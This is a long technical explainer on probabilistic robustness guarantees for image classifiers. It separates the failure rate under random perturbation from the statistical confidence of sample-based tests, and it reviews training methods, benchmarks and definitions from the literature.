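# Probabilistic robust accuracy: two-level guarantees for classifiers under random perturbation

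## What a robustness guarantee for a classifier promises

Probabilistic robust accuracy measures how well a classifier withstands small random changes to its inputs. It is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before any change and under all but a small, pre-set fraction of such changes. Nobody can calculate exactly what fraction of changes cause a neural network to err, so engineers estimate it from a limited number of random trials. A guarantee therefore has two levels, each with its own probability. The first is the probability that the classifier errs on a randomly changed input, and the second is the probability that the trials lead to a wrong conclusion about that error rate. The two are easy to confuse, especially when both are 5%.

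### Accuracy and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite set of classes. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which labels each email "spam" or "non-spam". Researchers often compare image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

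A classifier's test accuracy is the share of labelled examples it gets right in a set that was not used for training. It estimates the probability that the classifier will label a new input from the same population correctly. By the law of large numbers, this estimate tends to be close to the true probability when the test set is large, as Mu and Lim (2025) recall in *Get Global Guarantees*.

Test accuracy measures how often a classifier labels unmodified test inputs correctly, and gives no information about inputs close to them. A perturbation is a small change to an input. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change considered, measured in some norm (a rule for the size of a change). A common choice for CIFAR-10 is the maximum norm with ε = 8/255, which lets each red, green and blue value of each pixel move by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. A person normally still sees the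 same picture after such a change.

A classifier h takes an input x, whose correct label is y, and returns the answer h(x). If h(x) = y, an adversarial example is an input x′ within distance ε of x for which h(x′) ≠ y. Zhang and Sun describe how removing one unimportant word may change a spam filter's answer from "spam" to "non-spam". Distance in this case is counted in edits to the text.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to attack, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may alter each image within 8/255.

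### Bounding the worst case from two sides

The strictest guarantee against adversarial examples is that none exist. A classifier h has worst-case robustness at an input x with label y if h(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x. For a single input, this guarantee involves no probability. The share of inputs that satisfy it would be the natural robust counterpart of test accuracy.

Nobody can check every neighbour one by one, because even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has more than 10²⁰⁰ of them by Mu and Lim's count. Researchers instead bound the true share from above and below.

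Attacks give an upper bound on the share of inputs that are robust. An attack searches for an adversarial example, often by following the network's gradients towards a wrong answer. If the search succeeds, the input is certainly not robust, but if it fails, an adversarial example may still exist. A weak attack misses more of these examples and so gives a higher bound. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, for networks trained with one method, 51.31% of inputs survive a standard attack at radius 8/255, while 42.43% survive AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks commonly used as a benchmark in the field.

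AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as the most robust at this radius scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the same network at 73.10%, because a further attack made it misclassify more images, and ranks it second behind a network with 73.71%. The order of the two networks therefore depends on the choice of attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that evaluations of robustness often contain errors that lead to overestimates, and they started the leaderboard with this in mind.

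Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. One common technique computes an enclosure, a region that contains every output the network could produce on the neighbourhood of x. If the enclosure contains no wrong answer, the input is robust. If it contains one, the input may still be robust, because the enclosure is usually larger than the set of real outputs. The share of inputs with a completed proof, called certified accuracy, can therefore be lower than the true robust accuracy but not higher.

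Exact verification is NP-hard, so in practice the worst-case running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially. Faster methods solve a simpler, convex problem instead, and *SDP-CROWN* (2025) concludes that all of them must become loose once the perturbations are large enough.

The two bounds can be far apart. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both for a seven-layer network trained on adversarial examples and tested on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Under AutoAttack, 41.99% of the images survived. The paper gives the proved share as approximately 0%, because the verifier completed no proof for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few to estimate a percentage precisely, but even a generous estimate leaves a very wide range for the network's true robust share.

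Training for provability narrows the range. When Melis and colleagues trained a second network of the same design this way, 36.69% of the images survived the attack and the verifier proved 35.84%, so the robust share is known to within a percentage point. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73.55% to 53.69%. The highest proved share in their comparison at this radius is 40.39%, from SortNet, an architecture whose outputs by design cannot change faster than its inputs. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also low, at 54.84%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise treats designs of that family as the state of the art here. The leaderboard's best network labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but its 73.71% under attack is an upper bound on its robust share.

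### From no bad perturbation to few

These difficulties made a weaker requirement attractive. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all, partly because the worst perturbation is hard to compute for a deep network and training against it reduces accuracy. For example, the 98 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel examined at radius 8/255 label 87.49% of unaltered images correctly on average, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

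The other argument concerns rare events. Robey and colleagues point to evidence that adversarial examples come from regions of very small volume. An input fails a worst-case criterion whether it has one misclassified neighbour or a million, and training to meet that criterion overcompensates for events that hardly ever happen. For similar reasons, control theorists and operations researchers had long replaced "always" with "with high probability". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *PRBench* that many applications need only keep risk below an acceptable threshold.

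To make "most" precise, one needs a perturbation distribution, a rule for drawing random changes. A frequent choice is the uniform distribution over all changes within the radius. Let δ be a change drawn by that rule. The failure rate at x is then

r(x) = Pr(h(x + δ) ≠ y),

the probability that the classifier errs on a randomly perturbed copy of x. The input is probabilistically robust if r(x) ≤ κ, where the tolerance κ is a small number chosen beforehand. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, credit Webb and colleagues with the underlying idea in 2018 and still use it in essentially this form, except that they count successes, 1 − r(x), where r(x) counts failures.

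*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets the probability as a long-run frequency. If someone kept drawing independent perturbations of the same image, the share of wrong answers would settle at r(x). On this reading, r(x) is a fixed but unknown property of the classifier, the image, its label and the perturbation distribution.

The argument from rare events holds only when the perturbation is random. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) distinguishes noise, which arises unintentionally when people generate or collect data, from adversarial perturbations, which are produced by optimisation. A failure rate of one in a million may be negligible to a camera maker, but an attacker who can search the neighbourhood needs only one misclassified point.

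Measured accuracy falls much less under random perturbation than under attack. *PixelDefend* (2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3% under random perturbations of size 8 on the 255-step scale. At that radius, attacks reduced the accuracy of the ordinary network on RobustBench from 94.78% to 0%. These are two different networks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

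Geometry explains much of why classifiers tolerate larger random perturbations than adversarial ones. A linear classifier's output depends on the input's position along a single direction, and an attacker pushes straight along it. A random perturbation in d dimensions is spread over all of them, so typically only about 1/√d of its length falls along that direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that linear classifiers tolerate random noise larger than adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55. Deep networks are not linear, but Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply and finds that they are also robust to random noise.

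High test accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness to random noise, so the failure rate under noise has to be measured separately. *PixelDefend* gives a contrived counterexample, a classifier that answers normally on images that a second, generative model scores as natural and guesses at random on all others. By the paper's calculation, it would reach about 90.6% accuracy on the ordinary test set and about 11.0% on randomly perturbed images.

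Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained networks in *PRBench* and found that training against attacks generally also improved robustness to random perturbations, while training for random perturbations did not give the same protection against attacks. A small r(x) indicates robustness to noise, but even a perfectly reliable certificate that r(x) is at most 5% would allow one perturbation in twenty to be an adversarial example.

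### What a finite sample can establish

Since r(x) is a long-run frequency, we can estimate it by drawing random perturbations of x and counting how many fail. A random sample of size n consists of n perturbed copies of x, each drawn independently by the same rule, so each fails with probability r(x). If the copies tended to resemble one another, they would give less information about r(x) than n independent copies.

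Let K be the number of failures in the sample. K behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and statisticians call its distribution binomial:

Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) · r(x)ᵏ · (1 − r(x))ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n copies fail. With a failure rate of 5% and 59 copies, the average count is about three. A particular sample may well contain five failures, or one, and now and then it contains none.

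A hypothesis test uses a rule fixed before anyone sees the data to decide from such a count whether to certify the input. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate r(x) exceeds the tolerance κ. The test rejects this hypothesis, and so certifies the input, only if the observed count would be improbable were the hypothesis true. A false certificate is one given to an input whose failure rate exceeds κ, and the significance level α is the largest probability of a false certificate that the tester will accept. An input that does not pass may still be probabilistically robust, because the sample may have been too small to show it.

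The confidence level, 1 − α, describes how the test performs over repeated samples. Suppose an image's failure rate is too high and the test is repeated on it many times, with fresh perturbations each time. At a confidence level of 95%, the image would fail to get the certificate at least 95% of the time in the long run.

### Fifty-nine copies of one image

For example, a classifier correctly labels a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. The tester sets the tolerance κ and the significance level α both to 0.05, then draws 59 random changes uniformly from all those within radius 8/255. The classifier labels all 59 changed copies "cat", so the image passes. At these settings, an image needs at least 59 copies to pass if none are mislabeled.

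The resulting claim has a conclusion and a warrant. The conclusion is that the classifier errs on at most 5% of random perturbations of this photograph. The warrant is that, had its failure rate been above 5%, a sample of 59 copies without a single error would have turned up with a probability of at most 5%. In symbols, the test concludes

r(x) ≤ κ,

and what backs the conclusion is the property

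if r(x) > κ, then Pr(K = 0) ≤ α.

The probability in r(x) is taken over a single random perturbation, while the probability in the last line is taken over samples of 59 perturbations. The limits on them are both 5% only because the tester chose that value for each. With κ = 1% and α = 5%, the claim would have the same form but require a larger sample.

Chance enters such a claim through the perturbation, the finite sample and the choice of input. Any one perturbed copy of the cat may fail even if failures are rare, and κ limits how often. Another 59 draws might have included an error where these had none, and α limits the risk that an image passes by luck when its failure rate is above κ. The cat is only one of the photographs the classifier might be given, so a statement about the classifier as a whole needs many images drawn from that population. A different draw of images would have given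 a somewhat different share of passes, and neither κ nor α, both 5% here, covers that variation.

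## The inner probability and its tolerance

The inner probability is the failure rate r(x), the probability that a classifier fails on a random perturbation of the input x. Whether r(x) ≤ κ holds depends on what counts as a failure and how often each perturbation occurs. The outer probability comes from testing this condition on a finite sample, and would disappear if we had unlimited computing time to run the classifier on every possible perturbation and learn r(x) exactly. We first treat r(x) as known to make the condition easier to understand.

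### What counts as a failure

The definition r(x) = Pr(h(x + δ) ≠ y), used by Robey and colleagues, compares the classifier's answer on each perturbed copy of x with the correct label y. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) compare the perturbed answer with the classifier's answer on the unperturbed input, so their rate is Pr(h(x + δ) ≠ h(x)). The two rates are equal if the classifier labels x correctly.

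The failure rate against the true label can differ greatly from the failure rate against the classifier's own first answer if that answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat" and keeps that label under every perturbation. Its failure rate is 100% against the true label and 0% against its first answer. If it instead labels 98% of the perturbed copies correctly, its failure rate is 2% against the true label and at least 98% against its first answer.

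Zhang and Sun also require h(x) = y, so that an input does not count as robust when the classifier keeps giving the same wrong answer. With this condition, both definitions count the same inputs as robust. A practical advantage of comparing with the classifier's own answer is that engineers can do it on inputs whose correct class is unknown.

The tolerance κ turns the failure rate into a yes-or-no property of the input. Published experiments mostly set κ at 10%, 5% or 1%, round numbers that don't come from any particular application. For a camera that classifies 30 frames a second, each with fresh noise, a failure rate of 1% means a wrong answer about every three seconds. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the system does with a single misclassified frame.

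Setting κ = 0 gives a slightly weaker condition than worst-case robustness. If perturbations are drawn from a continuous distribution, any single one has probability zero, so an input can have r(x) = 0 and still have an adversarial example.

### A linear classifier with 784 pixels

A small calculation shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. Suppose a classifier adds up all 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 greyscale picture and answers "bright" if the total exceeds a threshold. Random noise changes each pixel independently, by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

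The change to one pixel has variance ε²/3. Variances of independent changes add, so the change to the total has a standard deviation of √(784/3)·ε, or about 16.2ε. An attacker who darkens every pixel by the full ε lowers the total by 784ε. Measured in standard deviations of the random shift, the attacker's shift is

784ε / (√(784/3)·ε) = √(3 · 784) ≈ 48.5.

Now suppose a bright picture's total is 5 standard deviations above the threshold. A sum of many independent changes closely follows a normal distribution, which falls more than 5 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.00000029. The failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10 million, and a tester would need some three and a half million random draws, on average, to see one failure. An attacker needs to darken each pixel by only 5/48.5 of ε, about a tenth of the radius. The same calculation for other margins gives:

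| Margin (standard deviations of the random shift) | Failure rate | Share of the radius an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 3.4% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 10.3% |
| 48.5 | 0% | 100% |

Tightening the tolerance κ from 5% to 1%, or even to 3 in 10 million, hardly increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In this case, an input that barely meets a 5% tolerance is safe from adversarial perturbations up to about one-thirtieth of the radius.

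The failure rate is this low only because the pixels vary independently. Suppose instead that a flickering lamp causes the noise, so that all 784 pixels rise or fall together by one amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Each pixel still has the same distribution, and the classifier, picture and radius are unchanged. But the classifier now fails whenever the shared amount is below −0.103ε, which has probability (1 − 0.103)/2. This raises r(x) from 3 in 10 million to about 45%.

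### Choosing the noise

Trained networks show the same dependence, though less dramatically. For PRBench, a benchmark of probabilistic robustness, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. (Gaussian noise follows the normal distribution, and Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails.) At a radius of 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average failure rate on images the network normally gets right was 38% under uniform noise, 56% under Gaussian noise and 57% under Laplace noise. At a radius of 8/255, the rates were 2.4%, 3.8% and 4.0%, so an image whose failure rate is near a strict tolerance could easily pass under one kind of noise and fail under another.

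Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a tester who uses it must also choose its spread and decide what to do with draws that fall outside the radius. A claim that r(x) ≤ κ is incomplete without these details.

The perturbation can also be a rotation instead of added noise. If the angle is drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees, the radius is 10 degrees and r(x) is the fraction of that range at which the classifier errs. A rotation of a few degrees can change the pixels along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, so a low failure rate under pixel noise is weak evidence of a low failure rate under rotation.

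Real noise can also depend on the picture. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite camera noise that grows in dark regions and motion blur that varies with an object's speed. They argue that an assessor rarely knows the true distribution, and that the usual uniform or Gaussian noise is only an illustration.

Their answer is to replace the single distribution by a set P of admissible ones, all of which stay within the radius, and to judge the classifier by the worst of them. In terms of failure rates, the quantity of interest becomes

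sup { r_D(x) : D in P },

where r_D(x) is the failure rate under distribution D and "sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the largest value. The method is "non-parametric" in the sense that the definition does not assume any particular formula for the noise.

The result depends heavily on P. If P contains only the uniform distribution, nothing changes. If P includes the distributions that produce the same perturbation every time, one of them will produce an adversarial example whenever one exists, and Wang and colleagues prove that the measure then coincides with worst-case robustness. Restricting P to smoothly spread distributions would not be enough to prevent this, because if the misclassified neighbours of x fill any volume, however small, some smooth distribution is concentrated on that volume. P therefore has to be limited to noise distributions that someone judges plausible.

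In their experiments, Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped distributions of perturbations. A small network sets the position, shape and weight of each component, in some versions separately for every image. They draw a coarse noise pattern from the mixture, enlarge it to image size and squeeze it to fit within the radius. Training adjusts the small network to lower the classifier's score for the correct class relative to the highest-scoring wrong class, while the classifier stays fixed. Finally, they draw fresh noise from the trained mixture and count errors on test images.

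For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 16/255, the average success rate was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the learned noise and 0.00% under AutoAttack. For all twelve combinations of network and dataset, the success rate under the learned noise fell between the rates under the fixed noises and those under the attacks. Part of the drop from uniform to learned noise may occur because the learned noise is enlarged from a coarse pattern, which makes neighbouring pixels change together.

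The estimate is conservative compared with uniform noise, as Wang and colleagues call it, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound on the success rate, because the search for the worst mixture can stop before finding it, just as an attack can. This seems to have happened in their experiments. A mixture that can vary with the image can also stay the same for every image, so the worst image-dependent mixture must be at least as damaging as the worst fixed one. Yet in a comparison at 16/255, the image-dependent search ended at a success rate of 84.17% and the fixed one at 73.25%. The most damaging noise depended only on the image's label and gave 64.88%, while the search that could use both label and image got no lower than 76.27%. The more flexible searches therefore missed more damaging mixtures, and the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate does not fit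 these results.

### Training against the worst few per cent

In 2022, Robey and colleagues built a training method around the condition r(x) ≤ κ. Ideally, training would minimise the share of inputs whose failure rate exceeds κ, but that share jumps as the network's weights change and gives no useful gradient. The method instead uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.

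For one image, consider the losses under all possible perturbations, and find the smallest value that at most a fraction κ of them exceed. In finance this number is called value-at-risk. It takes no account of how bad the excluded losses are, which is what a tolerance is supposed to allow, but it is hard to minimise. Robey and colleagues replace it with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst fraction κ of perturbations:

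CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L(δ) − t, 0)] / κ },

where L(δ) is the loss under perturbation δ and E is the average over random perturbations. This average is never smaller than the value-at-risk, so lowering it lowers an upper limit on the quantity of interest. The minimisation over t is also convex for any network, which means that simple gradient steps can't get stuck in a false minimum.

In each round of training, the algorithm draws random perturbations of an image and takes a few steps to adjust t. It then updates the network's weights using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds t. With κ = 1, every perturbation counts equally, as in ordinary training on noisy images. As κ approaches 0, training concentrates on the perturbations with the highest loss.

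A result in the same paper generalises the 784-pixel example. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, and perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier at tolerance κ behaves as though each centre had moved a distance v towards the other. A flat cut at distance v from the ball's centre removes a fraction κ of its volume. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so v is small. With 784 dimensions and κ = 5%, v is about 0.06ε, while at κ = 0 it is ε. Robey and colleagues conclude that the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed κ between 0 and 1/2, but not when κ = 0.

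The experiments on CIFAR-10 used uniform noise at radius 8/255, with 100 random draws per image. The new method misclassified at most one of the 100 draws for 88.55% of test images, compared with 82.90% for the best competitor, a form of adversarial training, and 79.17% for ordinary training. The lead over the best competitor is 5.65 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than six. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.82%, compared with 94.38% for ordinary training. The lead was smaller on the other two datasets, at 1.8 points for photographs of house numbers and 0.2 points for handwritten digits. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences.

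The method was useless against an attacker on CIFAR-10, where 0.71% of images were still classified correctly. This is roughly what one would expect from the linear example, since the method trains on random perturbations.

### PRBench and the cost of adversarial training

Later comparisons were less favourable to this method. PRBench covers ten architectures and seven datasets, and it reports two kinds of metric over the test images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation. The first is the average success rate, which is the mean of 1 − r(x). The second is the share of images with r(x) ≤ κ, for κ at 10%, 5% and 1%. Zhang and colleagues estimate both from 100 draws per image, mostly at radii of 8/255, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12.

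Networks with the same average success rate can differ in how their failures are spread across images. If every image has a failure rate of 5%, the average success rate is 95%, and it is also 95% if one image in twenty always fails and the others never do. At a tolerance of κ = 1%, no image passes in the first case and 95% pass in the second. PRBench's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has an average success rate of 97.64% at radius 8/255, but only 89.82% of its correctly classified images meet the 1% tolerance.

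Zhang and colleagues say that the gain in probabilistic robustness from adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs produced by attacks, comes "for free". The table below gives some of their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The last column is the product of the first two, and estimates the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and, under perturbation, misclassifies no more often than the tolerance allows.

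| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct images with estimated r(x) ≤ 1% | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD, the standard method) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD, a variant introduced with PRBench) | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% |
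| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

The hybrid, AT-PR, searches for adversarial examples surrounded by large regions of error and trains on them. AT-PR and the two adversarial methods clearly do best in the middle column, which excludes misclassified images, but they lose accuracy on unaltered images. When the misclassified images are included, simple training on uniform noise does best, and standard adversarial training does worse than ordinary training.

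At larger radii the ranking changes, even on this stricter count. At 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the network trained on uniform noise has an average success rate of 70.48%, compared with 94.72% for KL-PGD. Multiplying these rates by accuracy on unaltered images gives 66.4% and 82.9%. Adversarial training therefore has an advantage when the noise may be stronger than the training allowed for. It is also the better choice against an attacker. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network trained with standard adversarial training classifies 46.34% of images correctly, while those trained on random noise get almost none right.

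Each pass through the data takes 3 seconds when training on uniform noise, 61 seconds with conditional value-at-risk and 160 seconds with the hybrid. The average success rate is 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images for standard adversarial training, and 3.9 to 4.8 points lower for the two methods based on random noise.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out misclassified images. They consider it inconsistent that the code of Robey and colleagues includes them, because an image that is "robustly wrong" should earn no credit. Both papers define failure against the true label, so a persistently wrong answer already counts as a failure, and including such images lowers the score. The concern would be justified if failure meant a departure from the classifier's own answer. The two versions differ in which images they cover, since Robey and colleagues include all test images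 and Zhang and colleagues include only the correctly classified ones.

The 2022 experiments and PRBench also disagree on whether conditional value-at-risk beats training on random noise, and the choice of denominator does not explain the difference. In the 2022 experiments, conditional value-at-risk scored higher at κ = 1%, 88.55% to 79.19%. In PRBench's results, it scored lower when all images are counted, 83.2% to 89.4%. Different training settings may be responsible, and the 2022 result is best treated as an early demonstration of the idea.

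### The ceiling set by uncertain labels

All these methods fail on some inputs, and some of these failures may be unavoidable. In a paper on worst-case robustness, Zhang and Sun show a photograph of what looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70% of such pictures really show cats, the best possible classifier labels them all "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs. It matters even for a familiar dataset like CIFAR-10, where human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the images.

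Requiring robustness increases the unavoidable error, because a classifier must give the same answer on neighbouring inputs even where their most likely labels differ. Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier could exceed 67.49% worst-case certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then asked how much a tolerance κ would raise that limit.

The analysis begins with μ_k(x), the share of x's perturbed copies that the classifier assigns to class k. The classifier's answer at x is consistent if that class has a share of at least 1 − κ. This requirement makes sense only if κ is below 1/2, so that at most one class can reach the required share. With κ = 1/2, a classifier that labeled half the copies "cat" and half "dog" could give either answer at x and pass.

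The optimal classifier therefore gives each input the answer it gives most often on that input's perturbed copies. Suppose it gives some other answer at x. That answer's share cannot exceed 1/2, because the most common answer has at least as large a share. It therefore falls short of 1 − κ, and x already counts as an error, so switching to the most common answer cannot increase the error.

The rule counts only the classifier's own predictions around x, not the true labels there, so a classifier that predicts "cat" for every input satisfies it. The best classifier agrees with the local majority, but this agreement doesn't show that a classifier is good.

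The rule suggests improving existing networks by classifying randomly perturbed copies of an input and taking a vote. The proof compares two answers at one input while holding the neighbours' answers fixed, but voting at every input changes those answers too, so an experiment is a useful check. Zhang and Sun tested voting with 100 copies per vote and κ = 10% on four datasets, using networks from three training methods. All twelve scores rose, by an average of 1.58 percentage points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where a network trained with data augmentation rose from 76.07% to 81.38%. In the same setting, a network trained with conditional value-at-risk rose only from 90.63% to 90.77%.

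Another of their theorems connects probabilistic with worst-case robustness. The neighbourhoods of two nearby inputs overlap, so the shares μ_k change only gradually from one input to the next. If 90% of the copies of x get the answer "cat", an input very close to x must still have "cat" as its majority. The optimal classifier follows the majority, so it answers "cat" throughout some smaller neighbourhood of x, without exception. For perturbations limited in the maximum norm, Zhang and Sun give the radius of this neighbourhood as

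ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of dimensions.

In two dimensions with κ = 10%, that is 55% of ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, it is about 0.05% of ε. At ε = 8/255, this is roughly 0.004 of a step on the usual 0–255 scale. Two different images stored in the ordinary way differ by at least one whole step, so the exact guarantee covers no other ordinary image file.

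Zhang and Sun prove this only for the optimal classifier, and it does not hold for trained networks in general. If a classifier is robust near x and its answer is changed at a single point, arbitrarily close to x, its failure rate under continuous noise stays the same, but it loses worst-case robustness in every neighbourhood of x that contains the point. A low r(x) on a real network therefore does not guarantee a safe zone of any size around x.

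The ceiling on probabilistic robust accuracy at tolerance κ is no higher than the best possible worst-case robust accuracy over the smaller neighbourhood. For images, that neighbourhood's radius is so small that the ceiling is close to the one for ordinary accuracy. The ceiling never falls as κ grows, because every input that counts towards a classifier's score at one tolerance still counts at a larger one, and more inputs may qualify. Raising κ can therefore improve a score without any change to the network.

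In the experiments, the ceiling on probabilistic robust accuracy rose steeply while the tolerance κ was small and then flattened. Its slope at κ = 10% was more than 150 times its slope at 40%. On the image datasets at κ = 10%, the ceiling was over 27% higher than the worst-case ceiling. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset whose classes were finely interwoven, it stayed close to the worst-case ceiling and more than 20% below the ceiling for ordinary accuracy. The benefit of a tolerance therefore depends on the data as well as on κ.

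No network in Zhang and Sun's experiments exceeded the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with conditional value-at-risk came within 0.2% of it, which puts the ceiling near 91% at radius 2/255. However, Robey and colleagues had reported 91.45% at the same tolerance and a radius four times as large, which should be harder. In that harder setting, the PRBench network trained on uniform noise reaches 92.1% over all test images. These results may exceed the ceiling because it accounts for uncertainty about the correct label, while benchmark accuracy is measured against one fixed label per image. Zhang and Sun also acknowledge that a classifier that overfits the data may score above their bound. On a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, the calculated ceiling is then an estimate that depends on how one models the labels, and a network can exceed it without contradicting the theorem.

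## What the outer probability refers to

The failure rate r(x) is a fixed number, so the statement "with 95% probability, the failure rate is at most 5%" has no meaning until we know what else is random. Researchers make statements of this form about random inputs, random samples and random models. Two papers also print definitions that leave nothing random for the outer probability to refer to.

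### What can be random

A classifier in use receives inputs from some population. The expression

Pr_(x,y)( r(x) ≤ κ )

is the probability that a labelled input (x, y), drawn at random from this population, has a failure rate of at most κ. It equals the share of such inputs in the population, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. Mu and Lim point out that worst-case certificates involve a probability of this kind too. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates the probability that the verifier will succeed on a new random image.

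Now keep the input fixed and let the sample vary. The tester draws a sample S of n perturbations and calculates from it an upper limit U(S) on the failure rate. The property

Pr_S( r(x) ≤ U(S) ) ≥ 1 − α

means that, over repeated samples, the limit is at least as high as the true failure rate in a fraction 1 − α of cases or more. Here r(x) stays where it is and U moves. With 59 copies and α = 5%, U is 4.95% if no copy fails and 7.8% if one does. The tester certifies the input when U ≤ κ. A false certificate requires r(x) > κ ≥ U, so its probability is at most α.

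The classifier itself may also be random. If w stands for randomly chosen network weights and r_w(x) for the failure rate of the network with those weights, then

Pr_w( r_w(x) ≤ κ )

is the probability that a randomly chosen network has a failure rate of at most κ on this one input. Weights can be random because a method deliberately keeps a whole distribution of them, or because training involves chance. Taheri and Zamani, in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, take the second view. They model gradient-based training as a random process that unfolds step by step, and study attacks that corrupt the training data.

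These probabilities can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose 90% of the images in a population have a failure rate of 2%, the rest have a failure rate of 6%, and κ and α are both 5%. The probability over inputs is 90%. For any one of the 6% images, at least one copy in a sample of 59 fails 97.4% of the time, and in those cases the limit U is at least 6%, as it should be. If engineers retrain the network from ten random starting points and eight of the retrained networks have a failure rate below 5% on that image, their estimate of the probability over models is 80%.

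One can also avoid the nesting by sampling an input and a perturbation jointly. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* gives guarantees on a single probability defined this way, but that probability doesn't show whether failures are spread thinly over all inputs or concentrated on a few.

### The definition in PRoA

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, present a method for testing classifiers against random rotations, colour shifts, blurring and similar changes. Their first numbered equation defines when a network is "probabilistically robust with probability at least 1 − δ". They write δ for the significance level and τ for the tolerance. With the symbols α and κ, the condition is

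Pr_x′( p( h(x′) ≠ y ) < κ ) ≥ 1 − α,

where x′ is a randomly perturbed copy of x. The subscript on the outer probability is x′, and the inner probability p has no subscript, so it is unclear which of them the perturbation belongs to.

If the random perturbation belongs to the inner probability, then p is the failure rate r(x). Once x, y and the classifier are fixed, r(x) < κ is either true or false, so the outer probability is 1 or 0 respectively. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same definition, r(x) < κ, so the confidence level has no effect.

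Suppose instead that the perturbation belongs to the outer probability, as the subscript suggests. Then the inner probability concerns one particular copy x′. The paper assumes a deterministic network, so the network is either right or wrong on that copy, and p is either 0 or 1. It is below κ exactly when the answer is right. The condition becomes

Pr_x′( h(x′) = y ) ≥ 1 − α,

or r(x) ≤ α. Now κ has dropped out and α has become the tolerance.

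The paper cannot mean α as a tolerance, because its experiments use values of α as small as 10⁻³⁰. With a tolerance that small, certifying an image would require about 3 × 10³⁰ copies without a failure, even at a significance level of 5%. A significance level of 10⁻³⁰ is feasible. At a tolerance of 5%, an exact test needs 1,347 copies without a failure to certify an image, since 0.95¹³⁴⁷ is just below 10⁻³⁰.

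The repair is in the same paper. To state what their method guarantees, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend use an inequality whose outer probability is over the sample. Let μ be the true probability that a perturbation passes their check, m(S) the share that pass in the sample, and e a margin of error. Then

Pr_S( |m(S) − μ| ≤ e ) ≥ 1 − α.

The method certifies an input when m(S) − e ≥ 1 − κ. If μ is really below 1 − κ, this can happen only when m(S) exceeds μ by more than e, which has a probability of at most α. (The method also lets the sample size depend on the results so far, and uses a wider margin to allow for this.)

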